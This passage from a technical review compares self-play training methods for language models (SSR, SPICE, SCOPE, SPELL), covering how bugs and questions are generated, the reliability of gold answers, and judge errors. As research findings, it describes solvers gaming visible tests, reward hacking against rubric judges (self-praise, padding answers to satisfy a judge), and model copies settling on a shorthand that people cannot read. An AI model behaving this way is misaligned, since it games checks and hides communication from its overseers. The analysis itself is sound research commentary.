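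The solver therefore gets no practice at working out what a user wants, noticing missing information or deciding what correct behavior should be. The benchmark gains show that its repair skills still transfer to written issues. But Wei and colleagues doubt that self-play alone can improve communication with people, since two copies of a model could settle on a shorthand that works well for the task but that no person would understand.

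Showing the solver every test also creates a risk that it will write code that passes them without fixing the underlying bug. In the shop example, it could return 0 only when the price is 10 and the discount is 15. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they recommend keeping some tests hidden in future versions.

### Working repositories are the scarce resource

Once a repository runs reliably, planting bugs in it takes little time or money. *SWE-smith* (2025), an earlier system for producing artificial bugs, compared planting bugs with collecting real issues on the Flask web framework. Collecting a real issue took about 207 minutes, while planting a bug took about 11 seconds and cost less than one cent.

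Getting the repository to run is harder. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports starting with more than 1,000 repositories and keeping 77, which yielded about 140,000 candidate bugs. Many repositories had no stable, ready-made environment, so the builders used an AI agent to install missing software and get the tests running.

Thousands of bugs from many repositories make better training data than the same number from one. When Xiao and colleagues extended their SSR run to five iterations on a fixed set of repositories, the gain on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 1.6 points in the first iteration to 0.2 in the last. They attribute the slowdown to increasingly redundant tasks. Wei and colleagues also tried training on only the 23 repositories that appear in their benchmarks. Despite this overlap, it worked no better than training on a larger set of unrelated repositories.

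### Anchoring invented bugs to real examples

A test can show that a change breaks a program, but not that anyone would make that change by mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what happens when a proposer is free to edit correct code in any way that makes a test fail. They worked with single Python functions and supplied the tests and correct solutions themselves. During training, the solver kept improving on the proposer's bugs, but its performance on bugs from other sources rose and then fell. They attribute this to the proposer drifting toward bugs that are difficult but unlike those found in practice.

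The proposed remedy is a collection of 900 reference bugs, divided equally among four sources. People planted some in correct code and made others by editing faulty code written by a model. The rest are errors that two language models made while trying to solve programming tasks. None of the reference bugs come from the tasks used for testing.

The proposer and the solver both train with the reference bugs. The proposer earns a bonus when its edit resembles the five most similar reference edits more closely than its recent bugs did. Another model measures this similarity by converting each edit into a list of numbers. The solver sometimes trains on a reference bug instead of an invented one.

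The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 127 new tasks, with one bug from each source per task. The table shows the percentage of bugs it fixed.

| Source of the test bugs | Before training | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted by people in correct code | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Model-written code edited by people | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
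| Errors by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Errors by gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Anchoring raised the average by 7 points over plain self-play, much more than its two parts did separately. Alone, training the solver on reference bugs added 0.4 points and the similarity bonus added 1.8.

About three-quarters of the improvement came from errors made by the two language models. On bugs that people planted in correct code, the advantage was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks. The paper's statement that plain self-play gets worse on human bugs refers to a decline later in training, and plain self-play still beats the untrained model in the table. In a separate comparison in the paper, plain self-play scored only 31.7% on these bugs instead of 63.7%, possibly because the stopping points differed. With another base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B,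 anchoring helped more clearly on human bugs, scoring 58.3% against 50.8% for plain self-play.

The reference and test bugs also came from the same four sources, which favors the anchored method. On DebugBench, a separate collection of faulty Python programs, the anchored method scored 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for plain self-play. Anchoring helps most when the reference bugs match the ones the solver will face, so whoever chooses them must decide in advance which kinds of mistakes matter.

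### How closely planted bugs resemble real mistakes

Even the human-written bugs in that experiment were planted, since annotators were told to break working code. In real projects, developers usually introduce bugs while trying to do something else. According to *SWE-Hub* (2026), these bugs often come from interactions between parts of a program, which small local edits don't reproduce.

Some artificial bugs are easy to recognize. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates bugs planted in machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. The lowest-rated bugs are obvious sabotage with made-up comments justifying it, while the highest-rated look like honest mistakes, such as confusing the order of sorted predictions with their ranks. Simple changes may also be easier to spot. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve language models as reviewers of hardware designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 errors that a model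 had made while writing code, but only 9 of 504 errors created by changing a single operator in the same designs.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed three software engineers artificial and real bugs from the same code and asked which they would be more likely to encounter. Bugs made by asking a model to modify code did poorly. Bugs from models trained on 13,407 real fixes in reverse did much better, and the engineers chose them over the real bugs in 55.9% of comparisons for one version of the method and 61.2% for another. These results show that the artificial bugs look plausible to engineers, which is weaker evidence of realism than matching how often each kind of mistake occurs.

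These findings are consistent with SSR's better results when the proposer also undid historical changes. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that deleting whole pieces of code is less natural, because published projects rarely contain such gaps. Yet a solver trained only on deletions improved on real issues, apparently because rebuilding missing code teaches something useful about how a project works.

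In *BugPilot* (2025), Sonwane, White and colleagues tested the value of realism more directly. They had an AI agent either plant bugs on purpose or add new features, and kept the features that accidentally broke a test. The accidental bugs resembled real bugs more closely in their mix of types than the deliberate ones did, but they added an average of 416 lines of code, compared with about 6 for the changes in SWE-bench Verified. The difference in types may come partly from the instructions for deliberate bugs, which specifically suggested problems with shared data.

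The researchers then gave a 32-billion-parameter model, already trained on other bugs, about 1,200 additional examples of successful repairs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 49.9% with deliberate bugs, and rose to 50.7% with human-made code changes and 51.9% with accidental bugs. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on accidental bugs using the same method, its score fell from 41.1% to 40.4%. How a bug arises can therefore affect what a model learns from it, but the measured benefit of accidental bugs is small and did not appear in the smaller model.

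## Questions and answers drawn from documents (SPICE)

A Python interpreter and a test suite can check only code, but most of what people know is in ordinary writing. SPICE, which Liu and colleagues developed at Meta, draws its tasks from that writing. One model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with a gold answer, and the solver must answer the question without seeing the passage.

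### From passage to question

The corpus contains 20,000 documents, half from Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of mathematical web pages, and half from NaturalReasoning, a general collection. Each training step uses 128 of them. The proposer receives up to 5,992 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each document.

The proposer first receives a prompt to choose a format, either multiple choice with four options or free-form with a short answer such as an integer, a formula or a term of up to three words. It then receives a much longer prompt to write the question. The question must make sense without the passage, require several steps of reasoning, and not be answerable by finding a single sentence. The proposer must also return quotes from the passage and its own worked solution.

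The proposer gets up to 1,024 attempts per document to produce at least one valid question. The limit is probably so high because the models are base models, which have had little training in following instructions, and the prompt requires a long, strictly formatted reply. Liu and colleagues don't report how many attempts a document usually takes.

SPICE keeps eight of these attempts, preserving the full set's ratio of valid to invalid ones. The solver answers each valid question eight times, and a program compares each answer with the gold answer, accepting equivalent mathematical expressions but otherwise requiring an exact match. The solver trains on one randomly chosen valid question per document. Both roles update the same weights through Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

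### The proposer's reward

For a valid question, the proposer earns

reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

where v is the variance of the solver's eight rewards. As before, this equals p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so its maximum is 0.25.

| Correct rollouts out of eight | Variance | Proposer's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.234 | 0.99 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.188 | 0.82 |
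| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.37 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Malformed question | none | −0.10 |

The reward changes little near the middle and then falls steeply. With two correct rollouts, R-Zero's formula would give 0.5 where SPICE gives 0.82.

Liu and colleagues say that their reward captures the full spread of the solver's answers, while R-Zero's measures only agreement with the most common one. But SPICE calculates the variance from right-or-wrong marks, so four wrong answers count the same whether they are identical or all different. The more important change is that SPICE marks answers against one from a proposer with access to a document the solver can't see, instead of against the solver's own majority vote.

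### The passage supplies a number and the model supplies the inference

Liu and colleagues argue that documents prevent hallucination because both the question and the gold answer are based on real content. In a later account of the project, the first author writes that grounding "removes the fabricated-gold-answer failure mode". This would be true if every gold answer were a fact copied from the passage and a program checked the copy. SPICE's stated validity test covers only the format. Liu and colleagues prompt the proposer to leave the answer blank if the passage doesn't support one, but they describe no step that checks whether the quotes match the passage or support the answer.

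In an example from the SPICE paper, a passage gives the diameter of the Sun as 1,391,000 km, the diameter of the Moon as 3,475 km and the distance from Earth to the Sun as 149,600,000 km. It also explains that the Moon and the Sun appear the same size in a solar eclipse. At training step 50, the proposer asks for the diameter of the Moon, and the gold answer is stated in the passage.

At step 480, the proposer invents a planet whose moon is also 3,475 km across, orbits 374,000 km away, and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question is how far away the star is, and the gold answer is option B, 149,600,000 km.

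The answer is correct. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, or 149.7 million km. The passage doesn't mention this planet. As printed, it doesn't give the Moon's distance either, so the proposer probably got 374,000 km by working backward from the intended answer. The model took the number 149,600,000 from the passage and added the inference that makes it the answer to this question.

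If the proposer had mistakenly put the moon at 187,000 km, the star would be about 74.9 million km away, which is closest to option D, 74,800,000 km. The gold answer would be wrong, but it would still be an exact copy of a number in the passage, and the question would still pass the validity test.

Questions that need several inferences are better practice than questions whose answers appear in the text, since finding a stated answer takes little reasoning. But an inferred answer is harder to check, because the passage can confirm only the facts behind it and not the inferences drawn from them. From the start, the prompt asks for questions that need several inferences, and the difficulty reward pushes the proposer further toward them as the solver improves. AZR avoids this problem because an interpreter computes its answers.

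### Citing a document and being supported by it

Huang and colleagues measured how many of R-Zero's labels were wrong, but Liu and colleagues report no such check of SPICE's gold answers, so the error rate of those answers is unknown. Evidence from other systems is mixed.

*VersionRAG* (2025) includes a benchmark of questions about documents that exist in several versions. Two annotators compared 120 of its gold answers with the source documents and found two wrong (1.7%). Two others were only partly right. One included an explanation that its source didn't contain, and the other was true of only one version of the document. The low error rate is encouraging, but these are the finished answers of a published benchmark, and a small base model that is rewarded more for difficult questions may do much worse.

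Other systems make more serious mistakes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined a system that answers questions about scholarly papers and found that it had invented performance figures and percentage differences that its sources didn't support. *AtomCite* (2026) has a separate task for checking whether a cited page supports a claim, and SPICE leaves out this check.

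In *DARC*, Fan, Ye and Lin (2026) tested more directly whether a document helps a model answer correctly. They had models answer questions with and without the source document and looked at the cases where the results differed. Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in most of the SPICE experiments, did better with the document in 50.9% of these cases, but in only 39.2% when the document was longer than 5,000 tokens. An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat better, at 53.9% overall and 48.7% on long documents. SPICE's passages can be just as long. These percentages don't give an error rate for SPICE, because writing a question is a different task from answering one, but a small model can evidently use a document badly even when it is the right one.

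DARC adds two safeguards. A separate model judges whether each question is grounded in the passage, and the gold answer is a majority vote among rollouts given the passage. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are still noisy. A grounded question can also have more than one defensible answer. One of their examples, based on a passage about monitoring network traffic, asks for the primary reason to balance load among routers. The gold answer is efficient measurement across the whole network, but the wrong options include avoiding duplicate monitoring and avoiding missed traffic, both of which the passage discusses as problems to solve.

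*SPARK* (2026) has a different remedy, designed for scientific papers, where the text rarely states how findings relate to each other. It converts the papers into a knowledge graph, a structured record of facts and the links between them, and then checks answers against the recorded facts. SPARK outperformed self-play that used plain text, and its lead was larger on questions that required more links. Software builds the graph automatically, so an error in the graph could still lead to a wrong gold answer.

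### Wrong answers that still earn a high reward

The difficulty reward discourages many wrong gold answers. If the solver never gives the proposer's wrong answer, all eight rollouts fail, the proposer receives a reward of only 0.04, and the solver learns nothing from the question.

This protection fails when the solver sometimes makes the same mistake as the proposer. Suppose six of the eight rollouts give the right answer and the other two give the proposer's wrong one. The recorded pass rate is 25%, and the proposer gets a reward of 0.82, the same as it would get with the right gold answer and a pass rate of 75%. The update then gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each right one −0.25. Shared mistakes are likely because the proposer and the solver are the same model.

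On a multiple-choice question with four options, a solver that guesses at random matches the gold answer a quarter of the time, even if that answer is wrong. If the solver guesses eight times, the proposer's expected reward for a question with an arbitrary gold answer is therefore about 0.68 out of a maximum of 1.

The evidence that questions become harder has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues tested a solver frozen at step 200 on questions from successively later versions of the proposer. Its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%, which they interpret as a sign that the questions got harder. But the pass rate would also fall if a growing share of the gold answers were wrong, as in R-Zero.

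The reverse experiment is more reassuring. The solver's pass rate on questions from the step-200 proposer rose from 55% to 85% over the rest of training. If most of those gold answers had been wrong, an improving solver would probably not have agreed with them so often. But this evidence covers only questions from step 200, before the proposer had moved on to harder ones.

A medium pass rate doesn't guarantee a good question, either. *CasePlay* (2026) reran SPICE on 4,281 medical case reports and sampled 5,000 questions that the solver had answered correctly half the time. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded them on whether they required several clues, needed multi-step reasoning and had plausible wrong options. Of these questions, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less out of 1. Training on only the better questions raised a model's average benchmark score from 63.1 to 64.3, compared with 63.5 for a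 random selection. The grades don't measure whether the gold answers were correct.

Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong answers do, as the titles *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) show. The second paper distinguishes a wrong gold answer from a faulty comparison with a correct one. Both errors are possible in SPICE. Exact matching, for example, would make the second error if it rejected "third law of motion" because the gold answer was "Newton's third law". The first paper cites evidence that Qwen models can learn from incorrect rewards in mathematics, so higher benchmark scores for a Qwen model don't prove that its gold answers were right. SPICE's results on OctoThinker, a family of models based on Llama, are more useful for judging the gold answers.

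### When the solver has to remember instead of reason

The solver doesn't have the passage, so it can't look up the answer. This gives the proposer an advantage even though both roles share the same weights. But if a question leaves out a fact that the solver needs and can't work out by reasoning, such as the diameter of the Moon, the solver can only recall it or guess.

Even the question about the invented planet depends on memory, because it describes the star as being as wide as the Sun but doesn't give the Sun's diameter. Early in training, the solver guesses that the star is 1,000 times as far away as the moon and chooses option A. Later, it recalls the Sun's diameter, sets up the correct ratio and chooses B, despite a small error in the division. Liu and colleagues present this as reasoning rather than memorization. The later answer is better reasoned, but a solver could also have chosen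 B just by recognizing 149,600,000 km as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

The corpus might therefore raise scores partly by familiarizing the model with the subject matter. For comparison, Fan and colleagues trained models to predict the next word in the same corpus, without any questions, and also ran their own version of SPICE on it.

| Model and training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
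| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, before training | 53.1 | 27.9 |
| After next-word prediction | 62.9 | 31.3 |
| After SPICE | 63.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before training | 63.3 | 33.1 |
| After next-word prediction | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| After SPICE | 67.9 | 36.5 |

On the smaller model, next-word prediction produced most of the gain in both columns. SPICE added only 0.7 points in mathematics and 2.2 in general reasoning. Training on the text alone is therefore a strong baseline, and the original SPICE paper doesn't include it. These results don't show that SPICE works by memorization, since the two methods could reach similar scores in different ways.

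*SPELL* uses documents to train a different skill, reasoning over long texts. Its questions also come from raw documents and have reference answers, but it adds a verifier to the proposer and solver.

### Comparison on four base models

Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with three alternatives on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general ones. The first two were R-Zero and Absolute Zero, which they ran using the published code. In the third, a fixed and much larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, wrote questions from documents, and only the solver trained. The table shows the average score across the eleven benchmarks.

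| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed stronger proposer | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average on every model. R-Zero and Absolute Zero scored almost the same on the two larger models, even though an interpreter computes Absolute Zero's gold answers and many of R-Zero's are wrong. Absolute Zero was 0.2 points higher on Qwen3-8B and 0.5 points lower on OctoThinker-8B. Reliable gold answers alone therefore made little difference to these scores. However, Absolute Zero was at a disadvantage because it trains only on code and none of the eleven benchmarks tests programming.

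The fixed proposer did worse than R-Zero on both 8-billion-parameter models, despite its size and its access to documents. Questions apparently need to adapt to the solver. *CasePlay* supports this, since freezing its proposer lowered the average from 66.2 to 63.2. In AZR and SSR, by contrast, training the proposer added little. Training may matter more for a document-based proposer because it can ask for anything from a trivial lookup to a long calculation about the same passage, so it has more to learn about what to ask.

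Of the 44 benchmark scores for SPICE behind these averages, 20 match another score for the same base model to one decimal place, either from an alternative method or from before training. Small benchmarks often produce ties, but 20 is surprisingly many, so results from other groups would be especially valuable.

Fan and colleagues, *CasePlay*, and *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) all report comparisons between SPICE and R-Zero. WIST is a self-play system that collects its documents from the web. The next table gives SPICE's lead in points. The benchmarks differ between rows.

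| Source | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | 2.0 | 0.2 | not tested | 3.2 |
| Li and colleagues (*WIST*) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| *CasePlay* | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | not tested |

SPICE was ahead in all ten of the later comparisons, which is good evidence that documents help. But its average lead was 1.6 points, compared with 3.8 in the original paper. On Qwen3-8B, the lead was never more than 1.3 points. The later papers each introduce a competing method, so nobody had much incentive to tune SPICE. Conditions also varied, as *WIST* gave SPICE only mathematical documents, *CasePlay* used medical ones, and Fan and colleagues took their R-Zero scores from another paper.

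### Removing the corpus and changing the tasks

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B without the corpus, which raised its score from 35.8 to 40.7. A matching run with documents reached 43.9, so training without them gave 4.9 of the 8.1 points gained. Removing the corpus takes away both the new material and the text behind the gold answers, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the other 3.2 points. Liu explains that the full system scores higher, at 44.9, because it also includes mixed question formats and the variance reward.

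Other experiments varied the type of document and the question format. The paper's overall scores don't always match the benchmark scores in its appendix, so the last column of this table gives the average recalculated from the appendix scores.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning | Reported overall | Recalculated overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General documents only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
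| Mathematical documents only | 53.4 | 29.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| Multiple choice only | 46.9 | 35.7 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Free-form only | 52.5 | 31.8 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| Both document types and both formats | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

Mathematical documents help most with mathematics, and general documents help most with general reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing document types and question formats gives the best overall result, but if the appendix is correct, the mixture has no overall advantage over mathematical documents alone or free-form questions alone. It does somewhat worse on mathematics and better on general reasoning, and mathematics counts for more in the overall average because seven of the eleven benchmarks test it.

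The last experiment compared rewards for the proposer. The variance reward scored 44.9 and R-Zero's formula scored 43.6. A simple rule that gives 1 to any question with mixed results and 0 to the rest scored 41.4, and Absolute Zero's formula scored 40.7. The Absolute Zero score is doubtful as a test of the reward, because its row matches the separate Absolute Zero baseline on all eleven benchmarks and so seems to be the same run, which trained on code instead of documents. The 1.3-point difference from R-Zero's formula is more informative.

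Liu and colleagues saw no sign that 20,000 documents were too few, and the first author concludes that the corpus, not the self-play loop, limits improvement. Results from *CasePlay* suggest that the proposer may also leave much of each document unused. On the medical reports, SPICE's questions eventually covered only about a third of the separate facts in each report, and further training added little because the proposer kept returning to the most prominent clues. Telling the proposer which part of the report to ask about raised the share to 42%.

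## Grading criteria drawn from documents when there is no single right answer (SCOPE)

SPICE can mark answers with a program because its gold answers are short. This doesn't work for reports, explanations or plans. Two good explanations of why a bridge collapsed may have almost no wording in common, and a bad one may contain all the right names and dates. Most self-play research has kept to tasks that a program can check, according to the survey *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026).

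The usual substitute for a gold answer is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular task should meet. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the share met becomes the reward. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (*SCOPE*, 2026) bring rubrics into self-play by having a model write them from documents. They call their system the first of its kind to need no curated data, although Huang, Chou and colleagues (*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, 2026) describe a similar one called POP.

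### From a document to a graded task

SCOPE starts with three copies of one model. The proposer and the solver learn during training, while the judge stays frozen.

The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and a task type (a long-form question, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing such as an essay). It searches Wikipedia one to three times and writes a task that should require facts from all of the searches. The judge checks that the task identifies its subject clearly enough to look up and is on the same topic as the article. The judge then writes three to five criteria from the task and the documents.

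The solver gets only the task and has to search Wikipedia for what it needs. It makes eight attempts, and the judge grades each answer one criterion at a time, with no partial credit. The judge gets the task, the answer and the criterion, but not the documents.

Suppose the article is about a lighthouse at Carrow Point, an invented place, and the task is to explain why the lighthouse closed and what became of the building. The judge writes four criteria:

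- Explains that a new harbor entrance took ships away from the lighthouse.
- States that the lighthouse closed in 1964.
- Identifies a local sailing club as the buyer of the building.
- Describes the building's present use as a bird observatory.

The solver's answer covers the harbor entrance and the bird observatory, but it leaves out the sale and gives the closing year as 1974, which doesn't match the correct year in the second criterion. It therefore meets two of the four criteria and scores 0.5. The answer also wrongly states that the lighthouse was the tallest in the country, but this doesn't lower the score because no criterion mentions height. If the judge had misread the article and written 1946 in the second criterion, an answer with the correct year would have failed that criterion.

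SCOPE calculates the proposer's difficulty reward with R-Zero's formula, but replaces the rate of agreement with the average rubric score of the eight answers. The reward is therefore highest when the average score is 0.5. The solver trains only on tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

A medium average score is less informative here than with right-or-wrong marks. If all eight answers about the lighthouse meet the same two criteria, the average is 0.5 and the proposer earns the full difficulty reward, but the scores are identical, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Kwan and colleagues defend the formula by pointing out that the variance of the scores can't exceed g(1 − g), but this upper limit doesn't guarantee that the scores vary at all.

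The solver also earns small rewards for using the right format and for searching. Because the judge tends to give long answers higher scores, SCOPE multiplies the rubric score by a length factor. The factor is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048.

### Results on three families of models

Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three iterations, with 20 steps for each role per iteration. They tested the models on eight open-ended benchmarks, which cover research reports, scholarly questions, planning, user assistance and creative writing, and on seven benchmarks of short factual questions, a kind of task that SCOPE doesn't train on. The table gives average scores.

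| Model | Benchmarks | Before training | About 9,000 curated prompts | SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-ended | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Open-ended | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short factual | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short factual | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Short factual | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

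SCOPE raised the open-ended averages by 5.4 to 10.4 points. The comparison models were trained on prompts collected for an earlier research system, DR Tulu, with rubrics from much stronger models, and the same frozen judge graded their answers. The two methods perform about equally well on open-ended tasks, which is a good result for SCOPE because it starts from only Wikipedia and a small model. But it needs more computation because it also has to train a proposer, write rubrics and filter tasks.

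Part of the gain comes from learning to use the search tool. Kwan and colleagues note that the models learned the format for repeated searches during the first iteration. That iteration produced 6.5 of Qwen2.5's 10.4-point gain and 5.1 of OLMo's 7.8, but only 2.0 of Qwen3's 5.4, so later training clearly added something else. When they combined one Qwen3 solver's searches with another's answer-writing, they found that both skills had improved after the first iteration. Better searching helped most on questions that require several linked facts, and better writing on simpler ones.

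Improvement also lasted longer than in R-Zero. Qwen3's open-ended average rose in each of six iterations and reached 44.8, although the last added only 0.4 points.

### Good criteria matter more than a larger grader

To test whether the proposer has to keep learning, Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first iteration and continued training the solver. Over the next two iterations, Qwen3's average rose from 39.7 to 40.5, whereas it reached 43.1 when both roles learned. The frozen proposer's tasks became too easy, with an average rubric score of 0.71 by the third iteration. Training the proposer accounted for a large part of the gain, as in SPICE but not in AZR or SSR.

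SCOPE then varied the size of the judge from 4 to 32 billion parameters, using separate models to write the criteria and to grade the answers. Changing the grader's size moved the final average by no more than 0.7 points. Compared with the usual 8-billion-parameter model for writing criteria, a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.5.

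This may be because the smallest model wrote vaguer criteria. For a summary of David Tuckman's plan to build an arena in Bellevue, Washington, its criterion required "key events and motivations", which almost any answer on the topic would provide. The 8-billion-parameter model's criterion required Tuckman's purchase of a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003. A solver can meet that criterion only by finding the fact, and a grader can easily check whether the answer includes it.

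Evidence from outside self-play also favors giving the rubric writer reference material. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, cites an experiment with HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Models scored 35.9 when trained on rubrics written with reference answers and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

### SPELL: a judge that only compares answers

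The judge in *SPELL* has a narrower task than SCOPE's, because it only decides whether two answers mean the same thing. The questions have short gold answers, as SPICE's do, but a correct response can word them differently. One model acts as questioner (the proposer), responder (the solver) and verifier (the judge). It is trained in all three roles, whereas SCOPE's judge stays frozen.

In SPELL, the questioner sees up to five new documents from a related set, along with its last three solvable questions and their sources, and writes a harder question with a gold answer. The responder then receives the question and the whole set of documents, including some the questioner didn't see, so it has to find the relevant parts of a long text. SPICE's solver has to answer without seeing the question's source.

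Before this, the responder tries the question without any documents. If it answers correctly, SPELL discards the question and penalizes the questioner. *SPELL* presents this filter as a guard against hallucinated questions, but it tests whether the question depends on the documents. A question with a wrong gold answer passes easily, because the responder is unlikely to guess that answer.

The verifier compares each response with the gold answer eight times. A response earns a reward of 1 if the majority of these comparisons accept it or if it contains the exact gold answer. For example, if the gold answer is "1,500 employees", the verifier can accept "a staff of fifteen hundred", which a text match would reject. But since passing either test is enough, a mistaken acceptance by either one produces a mistaken reward.

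The verifier earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. When this was its only training signal, its errors accumulated until it marked every response as correct. SPELL therefore trains it mainly on cases where the majority agrees with the text match. Removing this safeguard lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 47.2 to 45.7, and removing the verifier lowered it to 44.0. Replacing the text match with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, left the average at 47.2, so a small model seems able to do this limited kind of judging.

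SPELL improved all 12 models tested, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. On six long-document benchmarks, it raised the untuned Qwen2.5-7B from 26.7 to 40.6, above the 38.2 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Training the same untuned model on a fixed set of questions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, worked about as well, reaching 40.8. With a more capable starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the fixed questions produced no average gain, while SPELL added 2.0 points. After SPELL training, the share of questions this model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 66.9% to 74.5%, the 7.6-point gain the paper highlights.

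### What the documents leave to the judge

Unlike SPELL's verifier, which has a gold answer to compare against, SCOPE's judge has to decide what a good answer contains, and the documents can't determine that. An article on the lighthouse might include fifty facts, of which the judge picks four. SCOPE doesn't check those four against the article or check whether they are the important ones. Its relevance check covers only the topic of the task.

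That check is still useful. Without the two checks on tasks, Qwen3's average fell to 37.4 by the third iteration, slightly below its starting point. The proposer drifted toward generic tasks that had little to do with the article but still earned medium rubric scores.

SCOPE's instructions also call only for positive criteria, meaning things an answer should do. The lighthouse answer could therefore include irrelevant or false statements without losing points, as long as it stayed short enough to avoid the length penalty.

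In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show that training against rubrics can make a model's answers worse overall even when they score better on the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of SCOPE's starting models, on medical questions with ready-made rubrics and a strong judge. In a sample of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Three leading models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

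These rubrics were not SCOPE's, and the training lacked SCOPE's length penalty, but the result shows that a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Removing the judge is therefore only a partial remedy. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains on rubrics without a judge and matches GRPO's results, but it still depends on good rubrics.

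### Judge errors and answers that exploit them

Kwan and colleagues don't compare their judge's marks with those of people or stronger models, so its error rate is unknown. Mahmoud and colleagues tested several other judges against a panel of three leading models. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed an answer in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly failed one in 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the tested model most closely related to SCOPE's judges, wrongly passed an answer in 37.1% of its verdicts. It graded all the criteria in a rubric at once, so it might do better with SCOPE's instructions, which are stricter and have the judge grade one criterion at a time.

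Training makes such errors more common, because the solver learns which wrong answers pass. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the solver's newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the answer only implied. SCOPE instructs its judge to put one requirement in each criterion, but one of the published criteria for the arena summary requires two facts.

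This seems to conflict with SCOPE's finding that the grader's size hardly matters. One possible explanation is that facts such as a price or a date are easy to check. Another is that SCOPE's grader comparison was too short to show a decline. It lasted only 20 solver steps, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved on HealthBench for 200 steps under the weak judge before it began to decline.

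Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that reward hacking began after a delay. They gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and trained Qwen3-4B against it. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its underlying score stalled or fell, starting after 68 to 478 steps. Self-praise took longest to appear in one setting, but in another it lowered the HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

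SCOPE's main runs lasted 60 solver steps, which may be too few for many such habits to develop, although step counts from different systems aren't directly comparable. One habit did develop in that time. Without the length factor, Qwen3 wrote longer and longer answers to satisfy the judge and shortened its reasoning to make room for them. Its average had fallen to 32.8 by the third iteration.

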